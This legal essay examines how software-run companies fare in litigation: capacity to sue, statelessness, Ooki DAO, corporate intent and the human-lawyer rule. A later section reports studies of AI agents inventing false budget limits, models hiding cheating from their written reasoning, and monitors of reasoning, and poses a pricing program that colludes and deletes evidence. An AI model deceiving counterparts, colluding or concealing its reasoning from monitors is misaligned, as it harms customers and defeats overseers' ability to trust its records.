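Hoel and Aguirre say they have not worked out how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another, or how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. Nominee directors already present the second problem, and they might be just as willing to "control" thousands of M-corps. A signed form would not show whether such a person could overrule the software, but an inspector could find out more by asking them to cancel one of the company's payments.

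## Can it sue and be sued in its own name?

A software-run company can sue in its own name, for example to collect $12,000 from a customer, and can be sued in its own name, for example by a cyclist injured by its van. A company needs the right legal status to be a party to a lawsuit, and a plaintiff needs an injury and a way to deliver the court papers. These requirements don't depend on who controls the company, but control matters when someone has to decide to sue or has to testify.

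### Capacity, injury and notice

Capacity to sue is a party's legal ability to take part in a lawsuit. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 17(b) (OpenJurist, *28 USC Appendix Rule 17*), a corporation's capacity depends on the law under which it was organised. For most other organisations, it depends on the law of the state where the court sits. Courts disagree about which test applies to an LLC, but the disagreement rarely matters because state statutes let both corporations and LLCs sue and be sued.

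An organisation can have many people in it and still lack the capacity to sue or be sued. In 2013 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit rejected a disability claim against a school of medicine because state law did not let anyone sue the school separately. The court described capacity as a party's "personal right to litigate".

To sue in federal court, the company also needs standing, which means that it has itself suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. An unpaid bill is enough, because the company is owed the money no matter who runs it. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a case brought in the name of the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins, a federal appeals court wrote that the Constitution does not prevent Congress from letting animals sue, just as it does not prevent suits by corporations or ships. The animals lost because no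 statute gave them that right, and no statute gives it to a program without a company either.

The plaintiff then has to deliver the papers formally, a step called service of process. Under Rule 4(h), an officer, a manager or an appointed agent can receive them for a company. Every Delaware LLC must have a registered agent. If the plaintiff cannot reach the agent with reasonable effort, Delaware's Secretary of State can accept the papers instead.

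Delaware requires each LLC to give its registered agent the name and telephone number of a natural person who will receive whatever the agent forwards. The freelance bookkeeper could be that person. If the company names nobody, the agent can resign, and Delaware cancels an LLC that fails to appoint a new agent within 30 days.

### Who decides to sue?

Whoever runs a company normally decides whether it sues. Under an operating agreement like Bayern's, if the program outputs an instruction to sue the customer for $12,000, that counts as the company's decision. The company then has to hire a lawyer, because a company cannot represent itself.

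Federal courts presume that a lawyer who files a suit for a company has authority to do so, so the customer would have to object and provide evidence. Objecting is easier in Texas, where a party can swear that it believes the other side's lawyer lacks authority, and the lawyer then has to appear and prove otherwise. The customer would ask who hired the lawyer, and the lawyer would have to answer truthfully that a program did.

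State company law determines whether a program's approval is enough to authorize a lawsuit. In *Price v. Gurney* (1945), the Supreme Court held that a federal court must dismiss a company's bankruptcy petition if the people who filed it had no authority under state law. A Delaware LLC's lawyer could produce the operating agreement and a record of the program's output to show that the suit was authorized. The customer could reply that only a person can manage an LLC. If the judge agreed, he or she would probably dismiss the case without deciding whether the customer owed the debt, and the company could sue again once someone with authority had approved the suit.

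But if the program chose whoever approved the suit, the customer could make the same objection. Approval can also come too late. In 1994 the Supreme Court refused to let the Solicitor General authorise a federal agency's petition after the filing deadline had passed. Before leaving, a careful founder would avoid the dispute by expressly giving a person or another company the power to bring suits. Delaware's draft bill would let only the member of an AI-run company start a suit.

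A plaintiff can sue the company without its approval. In federal court, the company usually has 21 days to respond. If neither a human nor a program instructs a lawyer in time, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, which would make the company lose without a trial.

### A citizen of no state

State courts hear most disputes about contracts and accidents. A federal court can usually hear one only under "diversity jurisdiction", which covers disputes over more than $75,000 between citizens of different states. No plaintiff can be a citizen of the same state as any defendant.

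A corporation is a citizen of the state that incorporated it and of the state where it has its principal place of business. In *Hertz v. Friend* (2010), the Supreme Court defined the principal place of business as the place where the corporation's officers direct its activities. A corporation with no officers has no obvious principal place of business, especially if its software runs on rented computers in several states.

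An LLC's citizenship depends instead on its members. In *Carden v. Arkoma* (1990), the Supreme Court held that a limited partnership has the citizenship of all its partners, and in *Americold v. ConAgra* (2016) it applied the same approach to a trust and its shareholders. Federal appeals courts treat LLCs the same way. The parties cannot agree to ignore this rule, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit explained in November 2025 in a case about a Wyoming LLC whose papers gave its principal place of business but not its members' citizenship.

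| Company | Citizenship in an ordinary diversity case |
|---|---|
| Corporation | State of incorporation and state of principal place of business |
| LLC with one member, an Ohio citizen | Ohio |
| LLC with 1,000 scattered members | Every state with a member in it |
| LLC with no members | Probably none |
| Two LLCs that own each other | Probably none |

The LLC with 1,000 members would share state citizenship with almost any opponent. It would also have to name all its members, because a federal rule requires each party to identify everyone whose citizenship counts as its own (quoted in *Desh Vegas, LLC v. AKR Events Inc*, U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada).

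Several federal courts have faced an LLC that seemed to have no members. In *Lehmann v. Davidson Hotel Company LLC*, a woman who had slipped at a hotel sued in state court, and the hotel company moved the case to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri. The company said that its only member was a holding company, which had no members. In February 2015 Judge Charles Shaw ruled that this made the hotel company "stateless" and sent the case back to state court. The same reasoning would make a whole chain of companies stateless if the one at the top had no members.

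Shaw had not known that an LLC could have no members, and he found only one earlier case like it. In 2004 ConnectU LLC sued Mark Zuckerberg, alleging that he stole the idea and code for Facebook. The trial court found that ConnectU had no members on the day it sued and dismissed the case. The appeals court reversed the dismissal in *ConnectU LLC v. Zuckerberg* (Selya, 2008). It held that a copyright claim added soon after the suit began gave the trial court jurisdiction under federal law, and in a footnote it called the trial court's reading of Delaware law "problematic". The trial court's decision, which later courts rely on, is therefore weaker than it looks, although the appeals court did not say that an LLC without members is a citizen of any state.

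In *Woods v. Hancock Whitney Bank* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana also found an LLC "essentially stateless" because state records listed a manager but no members. That is weak evidence, since Wyoming, where the LLC was formed, does not require LLCs to list their members publicly. But the defendants had to prove that the federal court had jurisdiction, so the missing information counted against them.

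Judge Richard Boulware, in Nevada, took the opposite view in *Hellerstein v. Desert Lifestyles, LLC* (Boulware, 2018). A company that had bought a golf course argued that it had no members and was stateless. Boulware found that Jon Brooks, a Californian, had lent it the purchase money, was entitled to its profits and directed its manager. He treated Brooks as its only member, and added that citizenship for this purpose does not necessarily depend on who counts as a member under state law. This reasoning may not help a company whose founder has really gone, because a court would have nobody to treat as its member. A founder who still took the profits could well be treated as a member.

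None of these companies was run by software, but being stateless should not depend on that. LLCs with many people involved can also be stateless. Snell & Wilmer's *Unincorporated Tribal Entities Are Stateless for Purposes of Diversity Jurisdiction* describes a ruling that companies belonging to a Native American tribe were stateless.

A stateless company can still use state courts, which have no such citizenship requirement. It can also bring claims under federal law in federal court. For example, the pump company could sue there under the federal trademark statute if a competitor copied its trademark. Large class actions have a separate citizenship rule. Inside Class Actions' *Illinois Court Confirms Majority Rule* (2023) reports that an LLC in such a case is a citizen of the state where it was organised and the state of its principal place of business, whoever its members are.

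The main danger is choosing the wrong court. Either side can challenge a federal court's jurisdiction at any stage, so a company could win $400,000 and lose it on appeal. After ConnectU LLC's suit was dismissed, its successor filed a second one, about two and a half years after the first, and the defendants argued that some of the claims were now too late. State courts are safer. Even if a state judge dissolved the LLC for having no members, the company could normally still sue for what it was owed.

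### Ooki DAO, a group without a company

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner's LLC, bZeroX, ran software for betting on cryptocurrency prices. In August 2021 it transferred control of the software to what became Ooki DAO. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that makes decisions through software on a blockchain. In this one, holders of digital tokens voted on changes to the betting software and on how to spend the fees. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, alleged that the founders thought the transfer would make the business "enforcement-proof".

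Ooki DAO had no address and no officers. When the regulator sued the DAO in September 2022, it delivered the papers through the help chat and discussion forum on the DAO's website. Someone soon acknowledged the lawsuit in a post on the forum. Four outside groups, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that a DAO was a technology and could not be sued.

In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2022), Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association. California lets plaintiffs sue such an association, meaning a group of two or more persons joined for a common lawful purpose, and he found that the token holders fit this description. He also had the regulator serve two token holders, Bean and Kistner, rather than rely only on service through the DAO's website.

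Nobody appeared for the DAO, so in June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment against it in the same court (*Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO*, 2023). He imposed a penalty of $643,542 ($214,514 for each of three violations), banned further violations and ordered the removal of the website. Because nobody had answered the regulator's factual allegations, he had to assume they were true.

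Orrick's reasoning depended on the fact that people governed Ooki DAO. If a program alone had controlled the software, there would have been no group of two or more persons to call an association. The regulator would have had to pursue the founders, or anyone else it could connect with the business.

In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (Chhabria, 2024), the judge let an investor's lawsuit continue against Lido DAO, which runs a cryptocurrency service, on the basis that it could be a general partnership. He did so despite the argument, recounted in JD Supra's *The "DAO Jungle" Chronicles*, that Lido was "just autonomous software that runs without human management". According to California Corporate & Securities Law's *Is A DAO A General Partnership, Unincorporated Association, Or Nothing At All?*, he added that Lido could otherwise be sued as an unincorporated association. This was an early ruling on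 the investor's allegations, and it made no finding about how Lido really worked.

A partnership is dangerous for the people in it, because each general partner can owe all of its debts. Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* describes a separate case in which people who had lost money sued participants in the DAO that became Ooki. The court let part of the case continue on the theory that the participants were partners, which would mean that someone with $500 of tokens could owe $400,000.

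With an LLC, the same person would normally lose only the $500. A plaintiff would also have a named defendant with a registered agent and would not have to prove that the participants formed a group. For software, the larger benefit is that the company can sue even when there are no people to form an association.

### Who testifies for the company?

During a lawsuit, each side can demand evidence from the other. If the injured cyclist sued the delivery company, the company would have to hand over relevant documents and data, such as delivery schedules, the program's logs and its messages to the driver. A software-run company might have a written record of nearly every decision, which could help either side.

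Once the company expects a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to preserve this evidence. If its program kept deleting logs every 30 days, a court could order measures to make up for the loss. The harshest penalties, such as a default judgment, require a finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of the data, which is hard to prove when no person did the deleting.

The cyclist's lawyer can also question the company itself under Rule 30(b)(6). The lawyer lists the topics, such as how the company set the driver's schedule and maintained the van. The company then has to name one or more officers, directors or managing agents, or other people who agree, to testify for it. The program cannot be the witness, because the rule calls for a person and witnesses have to swear or affirm to tell the truth.

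The company could name its bookkeeper as its witness, or pay an outside engineer to testify. The witness does not need to have seen the events, but has to give the information "known or reasonably available" to the company. To prepare, an engineer might read the logs, talk to the driver and run the program again with the same inputs. Rerunning the program should reproduce the decision if the software is deterministic and nobody has changed it, but may be impossible if the company rented an AI model that the developer has since withdrawn.

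The engineer could also ask the program why it chose the schedule. But a language model's explanation of an earlier decision is new text and may not describe what produced the decision. The witness would do better to rely on the logs and to tell the cyclist's lawyer which answers came from the program.

A company cannot satisfy the rule by sending someone who knows nothing. In *Resolution Trust Corp. v. Southern Union* (1993), a federal appeals court said that this amounts to not appearing if the company could easily have named a better-informed witness. "The software decided" is therefore a poor answer if the company can learn from its logs that the program cut ten minutes from every route to save fuel. If nobody can find the reason with reasonable effort, the witness can say so, but the company will then have to defend the schedule without being able to explain it.

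## Whose knowledge and intent count when no person made the decision?

The cyclist can win a negligence claim without showing that anyone at the delivery company meant any harm, because negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care. Many other claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended. A seller commits fraud only if it makes a false statement, knowing it is false or not caring whether it is true, and intends someone to rely on it. Most serious crimes and many regulatory offences, such as "willfully" failing to file a report, also require a particular state of mind.

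A company has no mind of its own, so courts normally treat the knowledge and intent of the people who work for it as the company's. If software made the decision and nobody knew about it, a court may have no knowledge or intent to attribute to the company.

American criminal law often sorts states of mind into the four levels of the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws. Suppose a badly wired pump electrocutes a customer. A seller who wanted the customer to die acted with purpose. One who was practically certain someone would die acted with knowledge. One who was aware of a serious risk and ignored it was reckless, and one who never noticed the risk but should have was negligent. Negligence is the only level a prosecutor can prove without showing what someone actually thought.

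### Two programs agree on a price

Suppose competition has pushed the price of a pump down to $700. A pump company's pricing program sends a message to its main rival's program, offering to charge $790 if the rival does the same. The rival's program accepts, and no human sees the messages. Over the next year, customers buy 2,000 pumps from the company and pay $180,000 more than they would have at $700.

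Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, forbids competitors from agreeing on prices. Customers who sue can recover three times their loss, here $540,000, and the Justice Department can prosecute price fixing as a crime.

The offence is the agreement, not the high price. If each program had stopped cutting its price only because the other matched every cut, there would probably be no violation, and the same is true of human managers. Software can learn to do this. The economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices against each other in a simulated market, and the models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude.

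The messages make the pump company's case different. Software can form a binding contract for a company with no human involved, so it would be odd if it could not also form an illegal agreement. That gives the customers a reasonable civil claim. But the Supreme Court has described an antitrust agreement as "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", and the company could argue that no conscious being made the commitment. A criminal prosecution would be harder, because the Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that it requires proof of intent.

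### When an employee's intent becomes the company's

In tort law, an employer has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit while doing their jobs, even if it chose and trained them carefully. Lawyers call this *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". If a company's van driver runs a red light during a delivery and hits a cyclist, the company is liable. It usually isn't liable for a crash the driver causes after borrowing the van for a weekend at the beach.

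The leading case extending this idea to crime is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). Federal law required railroads to charge their published rates, and the rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was usually 23 cents per 100 pounds. The railroad's traffic managers agreed to let one Detroit dealer pay 18 cents, to keep the dealer from shipping the sugar by water. The railroad collected the full rate and later refunded the difference. A jury convicted the railroad and its assistant traffic manager. The manager's fines came to $6,000 and the railroad's to $108,000.

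The railroad objected that its board had never authorised a crime and that the fine punished innocent shareholders. The Court answered that the managers had authority to set rates, and that the company could be "charged with the knowledge and purposes of their agents". The Court reasoned that otherwise many offences would go unpunished, since companies carried on most interstate business. Later courts have applied the rule even when employees disobeyed orders. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld an antitrust conviction of Hilton Hotels although its purchasing agent had acted against instructions.

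A human pricing manager who sent the pump company's message would therefore make the company guilty, because the manager would have authority to set prices, would know about the agreement and would have made it for the company's benefit. When a program sends the message, this reasoning fails on the second point, knowledge of the agreement. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, wrote on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that algorithms are not employees and have no mental states of their own, so "the liability inquiry quickly aborts". The company would still be guilty if an employee had designed the program to fix prices, but usually no such employee exists.

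A prosecutor could argue from the operating agreement that if the company adopted the program's outputs as its own decisions, it also adopted the program's aims. But adopting a decision is not obviously the same as adopting the state of mind behind it, especially if the program had no state of mind. The *Quoine* majority solved this problem by looking at what the programmer knew, which doesn't help if the program wrote its own pricing rule.

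The gap also affects some accidents. If the van drives itself through the red light, no employee has been careless. The cyclist has to show that the company was careless in choosing or supervising the software, or that the vehicle was defective. Either would be harder to prove than a driver's mistake.

### Adding up what different employees know

In a large company, each employee may know too little to be guilty. *United States v. Bank of New England*, decided by a federal appeals court in 1987, is the best-known attempt to deal with this. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by using several checks at once, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the total of what its employees knew at work, so if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank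 knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction and upheld the bank's conviction on 31 felony counts.

Other courts have resisted the idea. In *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (2010), the government sued a contractor under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who knowingly submit false bills to the government. The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar instruction because it would have let the government prove knowledge by "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected*, 2010).

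The Bank of New England decision is also limited, because it added up employees' knowledge only to establish what the bank knew. To find that the bank had acted wilfully, the jury needed either an employee who wilfully failed to file a report or "flagrant organizational indifference" by the bank as a whole. A teller gave evidence of the first when she testified that her head teller knew about the rule and once skipped a report because McDonough was "a good customer".

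Collective knowledge does little to help the pump customers. The bookkeeper may know that prices rose, and a shop assistant may know what the rival charges, but their combined knowledge does not include the messages. If the company has no employees, there is no knowledge to combine.

Organisational indifference is more promising. The trial judge told the jurors to consider what the bank had done to teach its staff the law, check that they followed it and respond to warnings. A prosecutor could similarly ask whether the pump company blocked messages to competitors and whether anyone, or anything, reviewed the program's logs. These facts don't depend on one person's thoughts. A court would still have to go further than the 1987 decision, which treated a corporation's acts as "simply the acts of all of its employees".

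### England's senior managers

English criminal law has traditionally been much narrower. For most offences that required a guilty mind, a company was guilty only if its "directing mind and will" was guilty. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, this typically meant board-level directors or others with ultimate control. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that the manager of one supermarket in a large chain was too junior to count.

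Parliament has since widened the rule twice. A 2023 statute made companies liable for economic crimes, such as fraud and false accounting, that senior managers commit within their actual or apparent authority. According to CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, section 250 of that Act extended this to every criminal offence from 29 June 2026. Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* notes that having reasonable procedures to prevent the offence is no defence.

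Whether someone is a senior manager depends on what they do, not on their title. Withers, another law firm, says the definition probably includes individuals who play a significant role in deciding how to run a substantial part of the business. The pump company's pricing program plays that kind of role, but it is not an individual. If the company's only director is a nominee who has never heard of the messages, section 250 does not make the company guilty.

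Competition regulators in Britain are better placed than prosecutors because they can fine a business that breaks the rules on price agreements negligently as well as intentionally. They would not have to find a senior manager who knew about the breach.

### Claims that need no guilty mind

The American and English rules both assume that a company contains people. Shruti Rajagopalan argues that this assumption is two thousand years old, since Roman associations, Hindu idols and modern corporations have all acted through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace" (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, 2026).

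Still, a lot of liability survives without them:

- **Breach of contract.** If the pump company fails to deliver 500 pumps, it usually owes damages whatever the reason. A supplier does not have to prove that anyone meant to break the promise.
- **Negligence in using the software.** As with the unsafe delivery schedule, a company can be liable for using a program carelessly even if nobody foresaw a particular accident.
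- **Strict liability.** A business that sells a defective product can be liable to injured customers however careful it was. Some regulatory offences, including many involving food and pollution, also require no intent.
- **Copyright infringement.** Copying a competitor's manual can infringe its copyright even if nobody meant to copy it. Intent affects the price, because a court can award up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful.

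Someone who can't prove fraud can often bring another claim that doesn't require intent to deceive. If the software tells a buyer that a pump is safe for drinking water when it isn't, the buyer may be able to sue for breach of warranty or for negligent misrepresentation, the claim on which Jake Moffatt beat Air Canada. The buyer would lose the chance of punitive damages, which courts usually reserve for malice, fraud or similar conduct.

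The overcharged customers are worse off. Their pumps work, and they paid the price they agreed to. Courts rarely allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses, so these customers have to rely on antitrust law, which requires an agreement.

Diamantis fears that companies will respond to this gap by automating too early. A business that faces liability for what its employees know, but not for what its algorithms do, has a reason to replace the employees before testing the algorithms properly.

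### Treating the software as an employee

One way to hold a company liable when no person made the decision is to treat its algorithm as an employee. Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, would do this if the company has substantial control over the algorithm and gets substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable for harm the algorithm causes, just as it would be for harm caused by a human employee.

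This would work well for an ordinary retailer, which owns the pricing program, can change its settings and keeps the extra $180,000. An algorithm-controlled company benefits just as clearly, but the program controls the company. A court could reply that the company owns the program and may replace it, but only the program can make that decision.

In *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, a post on the *NYU Journal of Law & Business* website, Brady objects that an AI system does not intend to benefit its employer as a human does. It is also unlike a rogue employee, Brady argues, because its conduct is inseparable from the system the company designed. Brady would instead treat AI as part of the company itself. The point about design is persuasive for a company that builds its own software, but much less so for one that rents a general-purpose model.

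Diamantis (2020) had already proposed something close to Brady's alternative in *The Extended Corporate Mind*. Some philosophers think a person's mind can include outside aids, such as an address book or a calculator, if the person relies on them enough. Diamantis applies this "extended mind thesis" to companies. Under his proposal, the law would sometimes treat a company as if it knew the information on its servers and intended the decisions of its automated systems.

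This suits an algorithm-controlled company better than the employee model, because it does not require the company to be its software's superior. The pump company would know about the messages because they are on its server, and it would intend to charge $790 because its program selected that price, so a prosecutor would not need to find a human being with that knowledge or intent.

It is hard to decide how much of its stored information a company should be treated as knowing. A company may store 40 million emails, sensor readings and customer reviews. If one review mentions a spark from a pump, it seems harsh to say that the company knew the pump was dangerous as soon as the review arrived. A sensible rule might count only information that the program used, or that a reasonable business would have checked. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) tries to make corporate knowledge measurable,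 so that courts could examine it through audit records. That would help with large stores of records, but someone would still have to decide how much access to information amounts to knowing it.

In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) sets out criteria for judging models of corporate liability for algorithms, including fair outcomes and a realistic chance of adoption, and concludes that most available models fail them.

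### Judging the program by what it did

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose two ways to avoid having to establish a state of mind. Where necessary, the law should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a claim against a human would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the law should instead require the people who design, maintain and use the program to act reasonably.

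Their main argument is that a common reason for requiring proof of intent doesn't apply to programs. The law often requires proof of a person's actual state of mind because a stricter rule might frighten people out of doing innocent or valuable things. A program has no liberty to protect and does not get frightened. They add that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one.

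The two proposals can lead to different results for the pump company. Under the presumption, the company would be presumed to have intended the higher prices, because they are a foreseeable consequence of promising a rival that it will charge more. Under the reasonableness standard, the customers would have to show that someone was careless, perhaps by letting a pricing program contact competitors at all. A company that had blocked every obvious channel might then escape liability, even though its program found another.

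Ayres and Balkin also assume that human beings are always behind the software, and call them "the real parties in interest". If the founder has left and the program has redesigned itself, the company may be the only remaining party to hold to the standard. That is enough for a civil judgment if the company has money.

A legislature could write its own presumption. Ayres and Balkin cite a December 2023 Senate bill on AI in finance that would have removed the need to prove intent for securities violations committed through AI. The defendant would have been liable unless it "took reasonable steps" to prevent the violations. Congress did not pass the bill. Delaware's draft bill also contains presumptions about what an AI-run company knows and intends.

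I think a rule like the Senate bill's would suit price fixing best, because it tells a company what to do.

A pump company could block its program's messages to competitors, check its prices against its costs every week and keep the results. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), is about an earlier safeguard, designing AI agents to obey the law. Using such an agent could be one of the reasonable steps.

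Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, agree that the law uses intent to allocate responsibility, not to describe someone's inner life. They would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for some purposes, such as contracts, but would not attribute criminal intent to the system, because punishment requires something that can deserve blame. They would instead ask whether the people or companies that released the system consciously ignored a serious risk.

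Recklessness of this kind could apply to a founder who knew that similar programs had fixed prices and released this one anyway. It is less useful against a company whose founder knew nothing and left long ago, and it isn't enough for offences that require purpose or knowledge. A court that convicted the company could fine it, put it on probation or, in some states, order it dissolved, but could not imprison it. Arbel and colleagues expect financial penalties to influence software that needs money to pursue its goals.

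### The defence that California removed

California has dealt with a narrower problem by barring one defence. Under Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The defendant can still use any other defence, offer evidence about causation or whether the harm was foreseeable, and argue that someone else was partly at fault.

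The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, found no example of a defendant who had won with the argument the bill forbids, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It cited Air Canada's defence of its chatbot as a failed attempt. Business groups worried that judges might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, and a late amendment clarified which defences remained.

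If the overcharged customers sue in California, the pump company cannot defend itself by saying that its program fixed the prices by itself. But the customers still have to prove an agreement. The company could argue that nobody there agreed to anything, and that pointing this out is not a defence. The section's wording seems to allow that argument, although a judge might see it as the forbidden defence in different words. The section applies only to civil cases, so it would not affect a prosecution.

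### Can reasoning logs prove intent?

Prosecutors rarely have direct evidence of intent, even against human defendants, so they ask the jury to infer it from conduct. In *New York Central*, the trial judge let the jury consider a letter marked "private and confidential", the railroad's roundabout way of paying the refunds, and a missing account book. The pump company's program might send its messages through an unusual channel and then delete them, which would make a human look guilty.

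Gervais and Nay argue that courts can draw similar inferences about software, and they report two experiments. In the first, an AI agent worked on a task while its tools kept failing. Over 50 trials, it often changed its methods but never its goal. In the second, pairs of agents held 100 negotiations over a software licence. They invented budget limits and cost constraints to get better terms, although their instructions did not mention such tactics.

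The first experiment shows that an agent can stick to a goal someone gave it, but this is weak evidence about a pricing program that was told to make a profit and chose an illegal method. The second experiment is closer to that case. The agent's messages in it contained false budget limits, which also shows why a court can't assume that an agent's messages are true.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a company can keep this text. Suppose the pump company's log includes the lines "If we both charge $790, we both earn more. I will delete this message before the audit." These lines would be as incriminating as the clearest email from a human manager. American courts generally don't treat a machine's output as hearsay, because the hearsay rule covers statements by people. The customers would still have to show that the log is authentic.

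A model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its decision. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models on tasks that allowed cheating. The models learned to cheat almost every time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

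Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of its intent. In another 2025 experiment, researchers at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning showed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but mostly stopped writing about it. A company that trained its pricing program to avoid incriminating words might therefore end up with less evidence of intent in its logs, while the program went on setting the same prices.

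A log that describes a plan to fix prices is much better evidence of intent to collude than a log without one is of innocence. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that a program meant to collude, and that a colluding program would reveal this in its log 25% of the time. If an innocent program's log would never suggest collusion, finding nothing should lower the judge's estimate only to about 43%. The 25% comes from one older model answering quiz questions, so the real rate for pricing programs could be very different.

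Logs are still worth reading. OpenAI researchers reported in December 2025 that monitors which read a model's reasoning caught misbehaviour much better than monitors which saw only its actions and answers. But a sentence that looks incriminating can also mislead. For example, "Matching the rival's price is safest" could reflect either an illegal agreement or legal caution.

If the company has kept a working copy of the program, an engineer could run it many times on the same market data with the channel to the rival blocked. If the price usually fell back to $700, the messages probably caused the increase, regardless of what the log records. If it stayed at $790, the agreement could still be illegal, but the customers would struggle to show that it had cost them $180,000.

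## Must it have a human lawyer to appear in court?

In most American courts, the company must have a human lawyer. People may represent themselves, but a company can usually appear only through a licensed lawyer, and the states license only humans. To sue a customer who owes it $12,000, the pump company has to find a human lawyer willing to sign the complaint.

### The rule and its reasons

American courts often trace the rule to *Osborn v. Bank of the United States* (1824). Ohio officials had seized money from the Bank to collect a state tax. When the Bank sued, the officials objected that its lawyers had shown no written authority under the corporate seal. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the objection. Chief Justice John Marshall treated it as settled that a corporation "can appear only by attorney", but he followed the courts' existing practice of presuming that a licensed lawyer has the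 client's authority.

The modern federal statute, section 1654 of the U.S. Code, *Appearance personally or by counsel* (2021), lets parties conduct their own cases "personally or by counsel". It does not mention companies, but courts have concluded that a company cannot do anything personally. The leading modern authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rowland v. California Men's Colony, Unit II Men's Advisory Council* (1993). A council representing prison inmates had asked to sue without paying court fees, under a statute that allowed this for a "person" who swore they were too poor to pay. The Court held that only a natural person could qualify, partly because the statute was written for people who might have to litigate without a lawyer, which an artificial entity cannot do, and partly because an entity cannot take an oath or go to prison for perjury.

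Because of *Rowland*, a company that has run out of money cannot ask a federal court to waive its fees under that statute, so it needs cash or a lawyer who will work for a share of the winnings.

Judges have defended the rule by arguing that people without legal training burden the court and the other side with confused and excessive filings, and are not bound by many of a lawyer's ethical duties. They have also argued that owners who accept the advantages of a company should accept its burdens. The Illinois Supreme Court has added that an officer who wants to sue may have different interests from the company, whereas a lawyer represents the company itself.

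The argument about confused court papers is weaker for software, which can now write a competent complaint. The other arguments still apply. A program has no licence to lose, and if it makes all of a company's decisions, the lawyer may be the only person who asks whether a lawsuit is good for the company.

### Companies with one owner

The rule applies even to a company with a single human owner. In *Lattanzio v. COMTA* (2007), Jim Lattanzio tried to bring an appeal himself for an LLC he alone owned. The federal appeals court in New York did not let him, because an LLC is legally separate from its owner, but it gave the LLC 45 days to find a lawyer and file the appeal papers again.

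Owners have tried to get around this requirement. One had chosen, as many do, to have his LLC's separate identity disregarded for tax purposes, and he argued that the court should disregard it too. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected the argument. Because the company is a separate legal person, Bayern's founder can leave it behind, but neither the founder nor anyone else can represent it in court as its owner.

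### What happens to a company without a lawyer

A federal court will usually give a company without a lawyer a deadline to find one. If the company misses it, the judge can strike its filings. The company may then have its case dismissed if it is suing, or lose by default if it is being sued. So if the delivery company's software filed an answer by itself in the cyclist's case, the court might still enter a default judgment against the company.

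Some state courts have applied a harsher "nullity rule", under which a document that a non-lawyer files for a company has no legal effect, so a lawyer cannot repair it later. The company can therefore lose a good claim if the deadline for suing has passed in the meantime.

The Illinois Supreme Court softened the rule in *Downtown Disposal Services, Inc. v. City of Chicago* (2012). Chicago had penalised a waste company, whose president said the notices had gone to an old address. A hearing officer refused to reopen the cases but told him that "you" had 35 days to appeal and which room to go to. He went there and filled in four printed forms. Six months later, before the city had done anything in the appeals, a lawyer took over. The city still argued that the forms were void and that it was too late to file new ones.

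The court held that even filling in the blanks was unauthorised practice of law. But it decided, by four votes to three, that this did not automatically void the appeals. It said judges should consider whether the non-lawyer knew the filing was improper, how much the non-lawyer did, how quickly the company found a lawyer, and whether the other side suffered.

Suppose the pump company's program files a printed form in Illinois to claim the company's $12,000, and the company hires a lawyer a week later. Most of these factors favour the company. Its weak point is knowledge, because the company could hardly argue that an AI model trained on thousands of court decisions had no information about the rule. If the program had instead argued the case for six months, a judge could reasonably dismiss the case.

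### Courts and agencies that accept someone else

Small-claims courts are the main exception in the United States, but their rules vary by state. In Wisconsin, a company's president can handle a small claim, but the other side may be able to prevent this by moving the case to federal court. In one such case, where the president had signed the company's complaint, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin (2005) required the company to have a lawyer. Illinois lets a company's officers and managers defend a small claim, but the company needs a lawyer to bring one, under a rule that the Illinois Appellate Court has quoted.

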